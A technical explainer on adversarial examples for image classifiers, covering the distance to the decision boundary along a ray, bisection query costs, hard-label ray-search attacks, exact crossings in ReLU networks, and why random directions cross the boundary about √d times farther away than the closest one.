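# Searching for adversarial examples along fixed directions in high-dimensional input spaces

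## Decision regions, adversarial examples and distance along a ray

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Its input is a row of d numbers. A 32 × 32 pixel colour image has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, so d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. At 224 × 224 pixels, d = 150,528. Dividing the usual 0-to-255 brightness levels by 255 puts every value between 0 and 1, so an image is a point x in a d-dimensional box whose edges all have length 1. Although the edges are this short, opposite corners of the box are √d apart, which is about 55 for d = 3,072 and 388 for d = 150,528.

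The classifier f divides this box into decision regions, each of which is the set of inputs to which f gives one label. The decision boundary is the surface on which the label changes. Suppose f correctly labels a photograph x as y, "panda". An adversarial example is an input close to x but across the boundary. A person still sees a panda, but f returns "wombat". Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, state this as three conditions: the new input lies within a chosen distance of x, both inputs have the same true class, and f labels x correctly but the new input incorrectly.

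A search that only evaluates f cannot check the condition on the true class. Moving far enough from a panda photograph produces an image that nobody would call a panda, and a new label there is not a mistake. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, drop the condition and count any perturbed input whose predicted label changes as adversarial. Work on directional search does the same, so it has to assume that a small perturbation leaves the true class unchanged.

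### Three norms

A perturbation is the vector δ of changes to the input's coordinates, and whether it is small depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the ℓ2 or Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change. For δ = (0.2, −0.3, 0.6), the three norms are 1.1, 0.7 and 0.6. For δ = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), they are 1.5, 0.87 and 0.5, so the second perturbation is larger in ℓ1 and ℓ2 but smaller in ℓ∞. The closest adversarial example can therefore change with the norm.

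The gap between the norms widens with the number of coordinates. Brightening all 3,072 values of a small image by one level out of 255, which no viewer would notice, gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.004, an ℓ2 norm of 0.22 and an ℓ1 norm of 12. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives 1 in all three norms.

The minimal distance R is the distance from x to the closest adversarial example in any direction, measured in the Euclidean norm unless stated otherwise. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines it as the norm of the smallest perturbation that flips the label, and counts a point exactly on the boundary as flipped.

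### The distance along one ray

Let θ be a direction, written as a vector of length 1. The ray from x in direction θ consists of the points x + tθ with t above 0, and because θ has length 1, t is the Euclidean distance walked. The directional distance is the point at which the label first changes:

g(θ) = inf { t > 0 : f(x + tθ) ≠ y }

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, built their attack on this function and defined it as a minimum. Later papers, including *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* by Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), use an infimum, the greatest number that no member of the set falls below. The difference matters only at the boundary. If the boundary point still has the old label and the new label begins immediately after it, there is no smallest t with a changed label, but the infimum still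 exists. If the label never changes along the ray, the set is empty and g(θ) = +∞ by convention.

If an attacker wants a particular wrong label k, the definition becomes g_k(θ) = inf { t > 0 : f(x + tθ) = k }. A ray that passes from "panda" into "wombat" at t = 0.8 and from "wombat" into "bear" at t = 2.1 has g = 0.8 and g_bear = 2.1. For every label that the ray misses, g_k is infinite. The targeted distance is never shorter than the untargeted one.

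Real images also have to stay inside the box. Cheng and colleagues limit t for this reason, so a ray that reaches the edge of the box without a label change has no crossing. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) instead clips each coordinate to the range from 0 to 1 and continues, which bends the path along the edge. Clipping never moves a coordinate further from its starting value, so the image the classifier evaluates is at most distance t from x.

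Every point other than x lies on exactly one ray from x, and this is what connects g to R. Take any adversarial example z at distance r. The ray through z meets a changed label at r or earlier, so some direction has g(θ) ≤ r. In the other direction, whenever g(θ) is finite there are adversarial examples on that ray at distances as near to g(θ) as one likes, so R ≤ g(θ). Together these give

R = inf over all θ of g(θ).

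To measure distance in another norm, one minimises g(θ) times that norm of θ. If θ changes all 3,072 coordinates by the same magnitude, each entry of θ has magnitude 1/55.4, so a Euclidean distance of 1.72 along θ corresponds to an ℓ∞ distance of 0.031.

A single ray thus gives only an upper bound on R. If the shortest crossing among a thousand rays is at 1.4, R is at most 1.4, but it could be 1.39 or 0.02. If all thousand distances are infinite, the search puts no limit on R. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects more generally to measuring robustness with attacks, because they give an upper bound on the necessary perturbation, whereas a security guarantee requires a lower bound.

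A lower bound on the distance to the nearest label change is a claim about every point in a ball around x, and labels along rays don't provide enough information to establish it. Weng and colleagues derive a bound from the classifier's internal scores. For example, if the correct label's score at x exceeds every other score by at least 2, and none of these margins can shrink by more than 4 per unit of distance, then the label cannot change within a distance of 0.5. It is difficult to find a limit on the rate of shrinkage that holds throughout the ball. Weng and colleagues estimated this limit from gradients at randomly sampled points. Goodfellow replied with a counterexample that rounds the input to 255 steps per unit before classifying it. The gradient is then zero at almost every sampled point, so the estimate indicates great robustness, although the classifier is about as easy to fool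 as it was without rounding.

### A straight boundary and a circular one

In the plane, we can compute g by hand. Let f label a point z by the sign of 3z₁ + 4z₂, so the boundary is a straight line through the origin, and start at x = (1, 0.5). Petersen and Zech show that the distance from x to a boundary w·z = 0 is |w·x|/‖w‖, which is 5/5 = 1 here. The closest boundary point is (0.4, −0.3), in the direction (−0.6, −0.8) from x.

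A ray at an angle φ to that direction gets closer to the line by only cos φ for each unit of its length, so it crosses the line at g = R/cos φ if φ is below 90° and never crosses it otherwise. Decreasing z₁ alone gives a cosine of 0.6 and a crossing at 1.67, while decreasing z₂ alone gives a cosine of 0.8 and a crossing at 1.25. This cosine is the alignment of the search direction. The same formula holds for a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions, because the ray and the shortest path to the boundary always lie in a common plane. An alignment of 0.1 therefore puts the crossing at a distance of 10R.

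Cheng and colleagues use a circle of radius ρ = 0.632 as one of their illustrations, with one label where z₁² + z₂² is at least 0.4 and the other label inside. From the centre, g is 0.632 in every direction, so one ray is enough to find R. From a point inside the circle at distance a from the centre, g = √(ρ² − a² sin² φ) − a cos φ, where φ is again the angle from the direction of the closest boundary point. With a = 0.3, R is 0.332. From a point outside the circle, g = a cos φ − √(ρ² − a² sin² φ) if the ray hits the disc. With a = 1, R is 0.368. The table gives g as a multiple of R.

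| Angle φ | Straight boundary | Inside the circle, a = 0.3 | Outside the circle, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30° | 1.15 | 1.07 | 1.30 |
| 60° | 2.00 | 1.28 | ∞ |
| 80° | 5.76 | 1.53 | ∞ |
| 90° | ∞ | 1.67 | ∞ |
| 120° | ∞ | 2.19 | ∞ |
| 180° | ∞ | 2.80 | ∞ |

When the boundary surrounds x, even the worst direction gives a distance less than three times R. When the other region is a small disc, most rays miss it. From a = 1, the disc spans 78° of the 360° around x, so about 22% of directions cross the boundary, compared with half for the straight boundary. The disc also shows why Cheng and colleagues say only that g is "usually" continuous. As the ray turns towards the edge of the disc, g rises to 0.77, then jumps to infinity when the ray no longer meets the disc.

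### Who runs such searches

One group of users wants to measure robustness. Chen and Gu average the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary over a set of test images. On one network for 32 × 32 images, which its designers had trained on adversarial examples to harden it, their own search put the average at 0.038. An attack called HopSkipJump put it at 0.060, and the one from *Sign-OPT* (2019) at 0.202. The network was the same each time, and only the quality of the upper bound differed. (The comparison is a little unkind to the two rivals, whose designers built them for the Euclidean norm.)

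The same experiments, now six years old, showed that some defences were weaker than they had appeared. One was adversarial interpolation training. A standard attack that follows the gradient of a loss function, with changes limited to 0.031 per coordinate, left 75.3% of test images correctly classified, but the ray search left only 46.9%. The gradient attack was stronger against the ordinary adversarially trained network, leaving 50.6% correct compared with 54.0% for the ray search. A ray search is therefore a useful additional test, but it doesn't replace the gradient attack.

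The other users are attackers with hard-label access, who see the predicted label but no scores or gradients. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-label Attacks*, give cloud vision services and biometric recognisers as examples of systems that often return only a label. The attacker can only make queries, each of which evaluates the classifier at one input. The label stays constant until the input crosses the boundary, so it gives the attacker no slope to follow. But the distance g(θ) mostly varies smoothly with θ and can be computed from queries alone, so the attacker can try to improve a direction step by step. Cheng and colleagues applied the idea to ensembles of decision trees, which have no gradients. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*,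 still minimise g(θ) over directions, and they test their attack on commercial services.

In the plane, one can draw all the rays and read off R. With thousands of coordinates, the task breaks into three questions. The first is how to find the crossing on a given ray, which takes several queries. The usual method is bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval whose ends have different labels, but *Sign-OPT* notes that halving alone is reliable only in a small local region. The second is which rays to try. Chen and Gu point out that a finite number of queries cannot cover a continuous set of directions. They consider only directions that move every coordinate by the same amount, up or down, but that still leaves 2^3072 directions for a small image, a 925-digit number. The third is what one can conclude about R from the rays tried when nearly all the others remain untested.

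## Locating the boundary on a single ray

With hard-label access, the only way to find g(θ) is to query points along the ray and compare their labels. Cheng and colleagues do this for the first ray of their attack as follows:

1. Query x + αθ, x + 2αθ, x + 3αθ and so on, at a fixed spacing α, until the label is no longer y. If this happens at step i, the label changes somewhere between (i − 1)α and iα.
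2. Bisect this interval. Query its midpoint, make the midpoint the new left end if its label is still y and the new right end if not, and repeat until the interval is no longer than a tolerance ε.
3. Return the right end.

The left end of the interval still has the correct label, but the right end has a wrong one, so the right end's distance from x is an upper bound on R. To ensure that the scan ends, Cheng and colleagues point the first ray at an image from another class. If that image is at distance 15 from x, a scan at spacing 0.1 takes at most 150 queries.

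Each bisection query halves the interval, so after k queries its length is α/2^k. This is at most ε once 2^k reaches α/ε, which takes

k = ⌈log₂(α/ε)⌉

queries, where the brackets mean rounding up. The scan before it costs ⌈g/α⌉ queries if it stops at the first crossing. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, give the same formula and note that no other method has a better worst case. The reason is that k answers, each either "still y" or "not y", can separate at most 2^k possibilities.

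Suppose the label changes from "panda" to "wombat" at g = 0.7342, with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.001. The scan gets "panda" at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.7, and "wombat" at 0.8, which makes eight queries. Bisection needs ⌈log₂ 100⌉ = 7 more.

| Query | Distance | Label | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.75 | wombat | 0.7 to 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.725 | panda | 0.725 to 0.75 |
| 11 | 0.7375 | wombat | 0.725 to 0.7375 |
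| 12 | 0.73125 | panda | 0.73125 to 0.7375 |
| 13 | 0.734375 | wombat | 0.73125 to 0.734375 |
| 14 | 0.7328125 | panda | 0.7328125 to 0.734375 |
| 15 | 0.73359375 | panda | 0.73359375 to 0.734375 |

The search returns 0.734375, which is 0.0002 too far. Making the bisection tolerance ten times smaller adds only three or four queries, but a finer scan can add many more. Reducing the scan spacing to 0.01 would raise the total from 15 queries to 78, with 74 for the scan and 4 for the bisection.

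### Additive and multiplicative tolerance

A tolerance of 0.001 is additive, so it allows the same error at every distance. That error is 0.02% of the distance to a crossing at 5 but 5% of the distance to a crossing at 0.02. Nelson and colleagues prefer a multiplicative tolerance, which stops the search when the right end of the interval is at most (1 + ε) times the left end. The search then queries the geometric mean of the two ends, √(ab), instead of their midpoint, and needs ⌈log₂(log₂(b/a)/log₂(1 + ε))⌉ queries for an interval from a to b.

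For an interval from 0.01 to 10, an additive tolerance of 0.001 takes 14 queries and a multiplicative tolerance of 1% takes 10. The number of queries for a multiplicative tolerance also doesn't depend on units. Measuring brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies every distance by 255, so an additive tolerance of 0.001 takes about eight more queries for no useful gain, while a tolerance of 1% takes the same number as before.

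The multiplicative version must start from a positive distance at which the label is still correct, because the geometric mean of 0 and any other number is 0. If no distance with a wrong label is known, Nelson and colleagues query at distances that grow doubly exponentially from that starting point. Starting from 0.01, these are 0.02, 0.04, 0.16, 2.56 and 655. Four queries are enough to show that the crossing, which is at 0.7342, lies between 0.16 and 2.56, but the steps soon become very large, and the search misses any narrow region that lies between two queries.

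### Starting from a previous distance

An attack that improves its direction in small steps has to evaluate g at many nearly identical directions. Since g usually changes little between them, Cheng and colleagues start each search at the previous distance v. If the model still assigns the correct label y there, they multiply the distance by 1.01 until the label changes. If the label is already wrong, they multiply the distance by 0.99 until the label is y again. They then bisect to an additive tolerance.

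If v = 0.734375, as in the example, and a new direction crosses the boundary at 0.7515, the labels at 0.7344, 0.7417 and 0.7491 are "panda" and the label at 0.7566 is "wombat". The published algorithm keeps the left end of the interval at v while moving the right end out, so the interval is 0.022 long and bisection takes five more queries, for a total of nine, compared with 15 for a new scan. Moving the left end up to the last "panda" would shorten the interval to 0.0075 and save another two queries.

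These savings depend on g changing slowly. If the crossing has moved to twice the previous distance, reaching it takes 70 steps of 1%. If the new ray misses the other region, the search keeps widening forever unless the program sets a limit.

The tolerance has to be small because the attack estimates slopes. Cheng and colleagues subtract two nearby values of g and divide by 0.005, so an error of 0.001 in the difference becomes an error of 0.2 in the slope. Much of the query count in ray searches comes from reaching this precision, and Xu and colleagues still list the "extensive binary searches" behind each value of g as an obstacle. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) argue in *ADBA* that three-decimal precision is unnecessary early in an attack, when most crossings are far beyond any acceptable perturbation. Their method compares two directions without locating either crossing.

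### Which crossing the search returns

Bisection always keeps a correctly classified point at the left end of the interval and a misclassified point at the right end, so the label must change from correct to wrong somewhere between them. This is not necessarily the first such change on the ray.

Along a ray, a classifier might assign the correct label A up to 0.31, the wrong label B from 0.31 to 0.42, A again from 0.42 to 0.78, and B beyond 0.78. By definition, g = 0.31, but the value a search returns depends on where its queries fall.

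| Search | First labels | Crossing returned |
|---|---|---|
| Bisection between 0 and 1 | A at 0.5, A at 0.75, B at 0.875 | 0.78 |
| Bisection between 0 and 1.6 | B at 0.8, B at 0.4, A at 0.2 | 0.31 |
| Scan at 0.25, then bisection | A at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, B at 1 | 0.78 |
| Scan at 0.2, then bisection | A at 0.2, B at 0.4 | 0.31 |
| Scan at 0.15, then bisection | A at 0.15, 0.3, 0.45, 0.6 and 0.75, B at 0.9 | 0.78 |
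| Scan at 0.1, then bisection | A at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, B at 0.4 | 0.31 |

A distance of 0.78 is still a valid upper bound on R, but it is two and a half times the correct distance of 0.31. A search that restarts from the previous distance can repeat the error, because it starts near 0.78 and never tests distances near 0.31.

The scan at 0.15 misses an interval that the coarser scan at 0.2 happens to find. The interval is 0.11 wide, so only a spacing of 0.11 or less is certain to find it. If an interval's width w is smaller than the spacing α, and its position relative to the scan's points is uniformly random, a query lands in it with probability w/α. A scan with α = 0.1 therefore misses an interval of width 0.02 with probability 0.8.

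Very narrow intervals arise even with simple decision regions. The disc from the previous section, with radius 0.632 and its centre at distance 1 from the starting point, gives an example. A ray at 30° to the direction of the centre is inside the disc for a length of 0.77, but a ray at 39.2° is inside only from 0.752 to 0.798. A scan of the second ray at spacing 0.1 finds the correct label at both 0.7 and 0.8, so it detects no crossing.

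Some papers obscure this problem in how they define the crossing. Wang and colleagues first describe the boundary distance as a point where the label is wrong but was correct just before, and then as an infimum. On the ray in the table, both 0.31 and 0.78 satisfy the first description, but only 0.31 satisfies the second. Bisection finds a point that satisfies the first description, but not necessarily the second.

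The two descriptions agree for some classifiers. Nelson and colleagues study classifiers with two labels where one decision region is convex, meaning it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. Examples include linear classifiers and anomaly detectors that accept everything inside a sphere. If the region around x is convex, a ray from x that leaves it cannot return, because the segment from x to the point of return would lie in the region. The ray then has at most one crossing, and bisection between x and any wrongly labelled point on the ray finds g. If the other region is convex, as with the disc, bisection from a wrongly labelled point also finds the first crossing, but a scan must still hit the region to find such a point.

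Neural networks have no such guarantee. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) examined a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Along a line on which only the distance to the other aircraft varied, they found an interval where the network advised "strong left" inside a stretch where it otherwise advised "weak left". Sampling the line at evenly spaced points had missed this interval, and they add that in practice it isn't clear how dense the sampling would need to be. Yet according to *SkelEx and BoundEx* (2023), the most popular numerical way to find a network's decision boundary is to move away from a data point in fixed steps until the class changes.

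### The edge of the pixel box and 8-bit rounding

Only the part of the ray inside the box [0, 1]ᵈ contains valid images. Coordinate i reaches the edge of the box at t = (1 − xᵢ)/θᵢ if θᵢ is positive and at t = xᵢ/|θᵢ| if θᵢ is negative, and the ray leaves the box at the smallest of these distances. For x = (0.5, 0.9, 0.2) and θ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the first coordinate reaches 1 at t ≈ 0.83, but the second reaches 1 at t = 0.125, so the ray leaves the box at t = 0.125. With thousands of coordinates, the smallest distance is usually tiny. If any xᵢ is 0 and its θᵢ is negative, the ray leaves the box at t = 0.

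Clipping keeps every image inside the box. In the example, the unclipped point at t = 0.5 is (0.8, 1.3, 0.2) and the clipped one is (0.8, 1, 0.2). The actual change, (0.3, 0.1, 0), has length 0.316, so a search that reported t = 0.5 would overstate the distance by more than half. The cosine between this change and θ is only 0.82, so the formula g = R/cos φ for a flat boundary no longer applies. From t = 0.83 onwards the clipped point stays at (1, 1, 0.2), so further queries are wasted.

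Bisection still works on the bent path. As t increases, no coordinate moves back towards its starting value, so the distance from x never decreases. Of the crossings on the path, the first is therefore the closest to x.

Saving the adversarial example as an ordinary image file causes a different problem, because it rounds every coordinate to the nearest multiple of 1/255. No coordinate moves by more than 0.002, but if the errors are spread evenly over that range, they move the image a Euclidean distance of about √d/(255√12), which is 0.06 for d = 3,072 and 0.44 for d = 150,528. Both distances are much larger than the error in the search, which may have located the crossing to within 0.001.

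Most of this movement is parallel to the boundary and harmless. If the boundary is flat and the rounding errors are unrelated to its orientation, rounding typically moves the point about 0.0011 towards or away from the boundary, regardless of the number of coordinates. This can still undo the result. At an alignment of 0.1, a point 0.001 past the crossing along the ray is only 0.0001 beyond the boundary, so rounding puts it back on the correct side almost half the time. Moving another 0.03 along the ray increases its distance from the boundary to about 0.003, which makes this unlikely.

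Alternatively, the search can round every point before querying it, which ensures that the returned image is misclassified. Coordinates then jump to their next level at different values of t, so the label can switch back and forth near the boundary over an interval of t roughly 0.01 long, and bisecting more finely than that gains nothing.

Directions that change every coordinate by the same amount are a special case. If x is an 8-bit image with 3,072 values, rounding returns x until t = 0.109, when every coordinate changes by one level and the rounded image is 0.217 from x. At most 255 different images follow x on such a ray, so bisection needs at most eight queries.

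### Exact crossings when the weights are known

Someone who has the network's weights can avoid sampling altogether for a large class of networks. A ReLU network alternates weighted sums with the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative values by zero. On a ray, a unit in the first layer with weights w and bias b receives

w·(x + tθ) + b = (w·x + b) + t(w·θ),

a straight-line function of t. Its ReLU therefore switches on or off at most once, at t = −(w·x + b)/(w·θ). Sotoudeh and Thakur compute these switching points for the whole layer and sort them. Between two neighbouring points every output of the layer is a straight-line function of t, so the same calculation gives the switching points of the second layer within each piece, and so on through the network. At the end, each label's score is a straight line on each piece. The label changes where one line overtakes another, which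 is one linear equation for each rival label.

A network with three ReLU units can produce the A, B, A, B ray from above. Let the score of A minus the score of B be

m(t) = 0.31 − ReLU(t) + 2 ReLU(t − 0.365) − 2 ReLU(t − 0.6).

For t above 0 the breakpoints are 0.365 and 0.6. The values of m at 0, 0.365, 0.6 and 1 are 0.31, −0.055, 0.18 and −0.22. The sign changes on all three pieces, and linear interpolation gives crossings at 0.31, 0.42 and 0.78. These four evaluations find every crossing that the scan at 0.15 missed. The same method handles clipping, because clipping z to [0, 1] equals ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), which one can treat as an extra layer.

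The work this takes depends on the number of pieces. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *Expressivity Saturation* that a fully connected ReLU network with layers of n₁, n₂, …, n_L units has at most (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)⋯(n_L + 1) pieces on any line segment. They also note that the number of label changes cannot exceed the number of pieces. For ten layers of 100 units the limit is about 10²⁰, so it rules out very little. A scan would also need a minimum interval width, which this limit does not provide.

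Typical numbers are far smaller. *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (2025) derives an expected one breakpoint per ReLU beyond the first layer, which would be roughly a thousand for the same network. The expectation is over random weights, which training changes. In three trained convolutional networks for 32 × 32 colour images, Sotoudeh and Thakur counted averages of about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces on lines from a black image to a test image. They also found more pieces per unit of length towards adversarial examples than in random directions, and up to five times fewer in adversarially trained networks.

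The calculation is quick for networks of this kind. *SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) processed 100 lines in 21 seconds on a small convolutional network and in 616 seconds on a large one, or about 0.2 and 6 seconds per line. But in 2019, a single run on a large network for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, took over an hour, mainly because of layers that take the maximum over groups of values. Storing the intermediate results often needed hundreds of gigabytes. The method requires every layer to be piecewise linear, which excludes smooth functions such as tanh. Ordinary computer arithmetic also slightly misplaces the breakpoints, so the result is not perfectly exact. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest a second pass at higher precision where this matters.

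An attacker who sees only labels can use none of this, but an evaluator can use it to choose the spacing of a scan. The evaluator computes the exact crossings on a sample of rays, checks how often a scan at spacing α misses the first crossing and returns a later one or none, and reduces α until such misses are rare enough. Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend the same kind of calibration for integrated gradients, which adds up a network's gradients along a line to estimate how much each pixel contributed to the output. The usual rule for choosing the number of sample points gave estimates that were off by 24% to 45% on their three networks.

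## How far away the boundary is in a random direction

A search that can locate the boundary along any ray still needs a way to choose rays. Without information about the classifier, the obvious choice is a uniformly random direction. The search can generate one by drawing d independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and dividing the resulting vector by its length. This works well in the plane. If x is a distance R from a straight boundary, half of all lines through x cross the boundary within 1.41R in the plane, but the corresponding distance for a 32 × 32 colour image is 82R.

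### Alignment with the closest direction

As in the plane, a ray crosses a flat boundary at R divided by its alignment. If n is the unit vector from x towards the closest boundary point, the alignment of θ is the product n·θ, so

g(θ) = R/(n·θ) if n·θ is positive, and g(θ) = ∞ otherwise.

Replacing θ by −θ reverses the sign of the alignment, so exactly one of two opposite rays crosses the boundary, and half of all random rays never cross it. (The exception is a line exactly parallel to the boundary, which has probability zero.) Searching in both directions along the line therefore always finds a crossing, at distance R divided by the absolute value of the alignment.

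The alignment of a random direction has a typical size of 1/√d, which is 0.018 for d = 3,072 and 0.0026 for d = 150,528. Rotating the axes leaves the distribution of random directions unchanged, so we can point the first axis along n, and the alignment is then the first coordinate. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is favoured over another, so each square averages 1/d.

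For large d, the alignment closely follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, so about 95% of random directions are within 2.0° of perpendicular to n for d = 3,072, and within 0.3° for d = 150,528. The same holds for any other fixed direction, and for pairs of random directions. A set of 1,000 random directions in 3,072 dimensions contains almost half a million pairs, and even the least perpendicular pair is typically about 85° apart.

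Half of the values in a normal distribution lie within 0.674 standard deviations of the mean. The median size of the alignment is therefore 0.674/√d, and the median distance to the boundary is √d·R/0.674, or about 1.48√d·R, when we search both ways along the direction. The table uses exact values for two and three dimensions, where the normal approximation is poor.

| Dimensions d | Typical alignment | Median distance, both ways | Distance within which 1% of lines cross |
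|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.41R | 1.00R |
| 3 | 0.58 | 2.00R | 1.01R |
| 784 (28 × 28, grey) | 0.036 | 42R | 11R |
| 3,072 (32 × 32, colour) | 0.018 | 82R | 22R |
| 150,528 (224 × 224, colour) | 0.0026 | 575R | 151R |

The mean distance would be a poor summary because it is infinite. Lines nearly parallel to the boundary are common enough, and the distances along them long enough, that the average of R/|n·θ| diverges. In a finite sample, one such line can dominate the mean.

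A Euclidean distance of 1.48√d·R over d coordinates is a root-mean-square (RMS) change of 1.48R per coordinate, whatever the dimension. If R = 0.2 for a small colour image, the closest adversarial example changes the values by an RMS of 0.0036, less than one brightness level out of 255. The median random crossing changes them by 0.30, or about 75 levels. This heavy, visible noise pushes many coordinates outside the valid pixel range, so clipping would change the path's direction long before the crossing.

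### The best of many random rays

A search can try many random rays and keep the shortest crossing. For N independent rays, the median of the largest alignment is the level that a single ray exceeds with probability of about 0.69/N. For a thousand rays, this level is 3.2 standard deviations, so the median distance to the shortest crossing is √3072·R/3.2, or about 17R. The next table gives such medians, with each ray searched in only one direction.

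| Random rays | Largest alignment, in units of 1/√d | Shortest crossing, d = 3,072 | Shortest crossing, d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 37R | 259R |
| 100 | 2.5 | 23R | 158R |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 17R | 121R |
| 1,000,000 | 4.8 | 11R | 80R |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.1 | 9R | 64R |

Going from a thousand rays to a million improves the bound on R by only a third. For very large N, the largest alignment grows like √(2 ln N)/√d, which is too slow for brute force to be practical. Halving the 17R that a thousand rays achieve takes about ten billion rays, each needing several queries.

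Liu and colleagues state a similar result for random sign directions, which change every coordinate by the same amount, up or down. Their theorem says that m such directions include one with alignment of at least ζ, with probability at least 1 − δ, if m ≥ −(ln δ)·exp(Cdζ²) for some constant C ≥ 1. With C = 1 and d = 3,072, this gives 1.5 × 10¹³ directions (printed in the paper as 1.5¹³) for an even chance of reaching an alignment of 0.1. That is far more than a typical target requires, since about 50 million uniformly random directions are enough. The theorem is also stated for every target direction, but it cannot hold for all of them. Every sign direction has an alignment of exactly ±1/√d with each coordinate axis, which is ±0.018 here, so no number of sign directions reaches 0.1 if the target is an axis.

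### The chance of a close crossing

The points at distance t from x form a sphere, and a flat boundary cuts a cap off it. The cap's share of the sphere is the probability that a random ray has crossed the boundary by distance t. This happens when the alignment is at least τ = R/t. In their 2015 paper, Fawzi and colleagues take the following bounds from a geometry textbook, valid for τ from √(2/d) up to 1:

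(1 − τ²)^((d−1)/2) / (6τ√d) ≤ P(alignment ≥ τ) ≤ (1 − τ²)^((d−1)/2) / (2τ√d).

Crossing within 2R requires an alignment of at least 0.5. For d = 3,072, the probability that a random direction is this well aligned is at most 0.75^1535.5/55.4, or 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁹⁴. The lower bound is a third as large, so the upper bound is close to the true probability. For d = 150,528, the probability is below 10⁻⁹⁴⁰⁰. These probabilities are so small because the cap's rim has 0.866 times the radius of the sphere, and in d dimensions shrinking every length by that factor multiplies surface area by 0.866^(d−1).

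The probability rises steeply at longer distances. About one ray in 70 million crosses within 10R, and 16% cross within √d·R, which is 55R. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) states that, for a flat boundary, the probability that random noise changes the label falls exponentially as the dimension grows, even if the noise is much larger than R. This holds when the noise is a fixed multiple of R. If the noise grows in proportion to √d, the probability approaches a constant.

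### Linear classifiers and other kinds of noise

Fawzi and colleagues used the cap bounds to prove the √d law for linear classifiers. They consider the largest distance at which at most a fraction ε of random directions change the label, and average it over the data. For ε below 1/12, they show that this average is between √d/√(2 ln(2/ε)) and √d/√(1 − 12ε) times the average R. For ε = 1% and d = 3,072, these factors are 17 and 59, and a tighter upper bound lowers the 59 to 38. The exact factor for a flat boundary is √d/2.33, or 24.

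They also measured both distances for support vector machines, which separate two classes by a boundary with a wide margin. The boundary is flat in the linear version and curved in the quadratic and cubic ones. The tasks were to tell handwritten 4s from 5s in MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images, and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs. They scaled every image to length 1 and tried 500 random directions at each distance, with ε = 1%.

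| Task | Classifier | Average R | Average random distance | Ratio | Flat boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | linear | 0.08 | 0.97 | 12 | 12 |
| Digits | quadratic | 0.19 | 2.15 | 11 | 12 |
| Digits | cubic | 0.24 | 2.51 | 10 | 12 |
| Photographs | linear | 0.04 | 0.94 | 24 | 24 |
| Photographs | quadratic | 0.03 | 0.73 | 24 | 24 |
| Photographs | cubic | 0.04 | 0.89 | 22 | 24 |

The ratios for the photographs are rough because the values of R have only one significant digit. The ratios still agree well with the last column, even for the curved boundaries. On the photographs, the linear classifier tolerated random noise almost as large as the image, although an adversarial perturbation of 4% of the image's length was enough to change its prediction.

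Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the law to other norms. They draw noise uniformly from the unit ball of the ℓp norm and scale it up until it changes the label with probability ε. They then compare its scale with the smallest ℓp perturbation that changes the label. For a linear classifier with weight vector w, the ratio is, up to constants that depend on ε,

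d^(1/p) · ‖w‖_q / ‖w‖₂, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For p = 2, this ratio is √d for every w. For p = ∞, it is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which depends on how w spreads its weight over the coordinates. The smallest ℓ∞ perturbation moves every coordinate by the same amount α in the most damaging direction, so the effects add up and the classifier's score changes by α‖w‖₁. With random noise between −α and α, the effects have mixed signs and mostly cancel, so the score typically changes by only α‖w‖₂/√3. If w has a single non-zero coordinate, nothing cancels, and random noise needs to be at most a constant factor larger than the smallest perturbation. If all weights have the same size, the ratio is √d.

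For a randomly chosen w, the ratio at p = ∞ approaches 0.80√d, which is 44 for d = 3,072. At p = 1 it grows like √(2d ln d), which is about 220 for the same d. The smallest ℓ1 perturbation changes only the most heavily weighted coordinate, which random noise almost never does.

The paper also covers Gaussian noise that is stronger in some coordinates than in others. Suppose the noise affects only half of the 3,072 coordinates, all equally. The factor is still √3072, or about 55, if these coordinates account for half of the squared weight in w, but it falls to about 41 if they account for 90%. Concentrating the noise therefore lowers the factor only if the classifier is more sensitive than average to the affected coordinates.

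### When the boundary is curved

Because random rays travel so far before they cross a flat boundary, even a slight bend can change the result. Let x be inside a ball of radius 50R, at distance R from its surface and hence 49R from its centre. A ray perpendicular to the nearest direction crosses the surface at

√(50² − 49²)·R = √99·R ≈ 10R.

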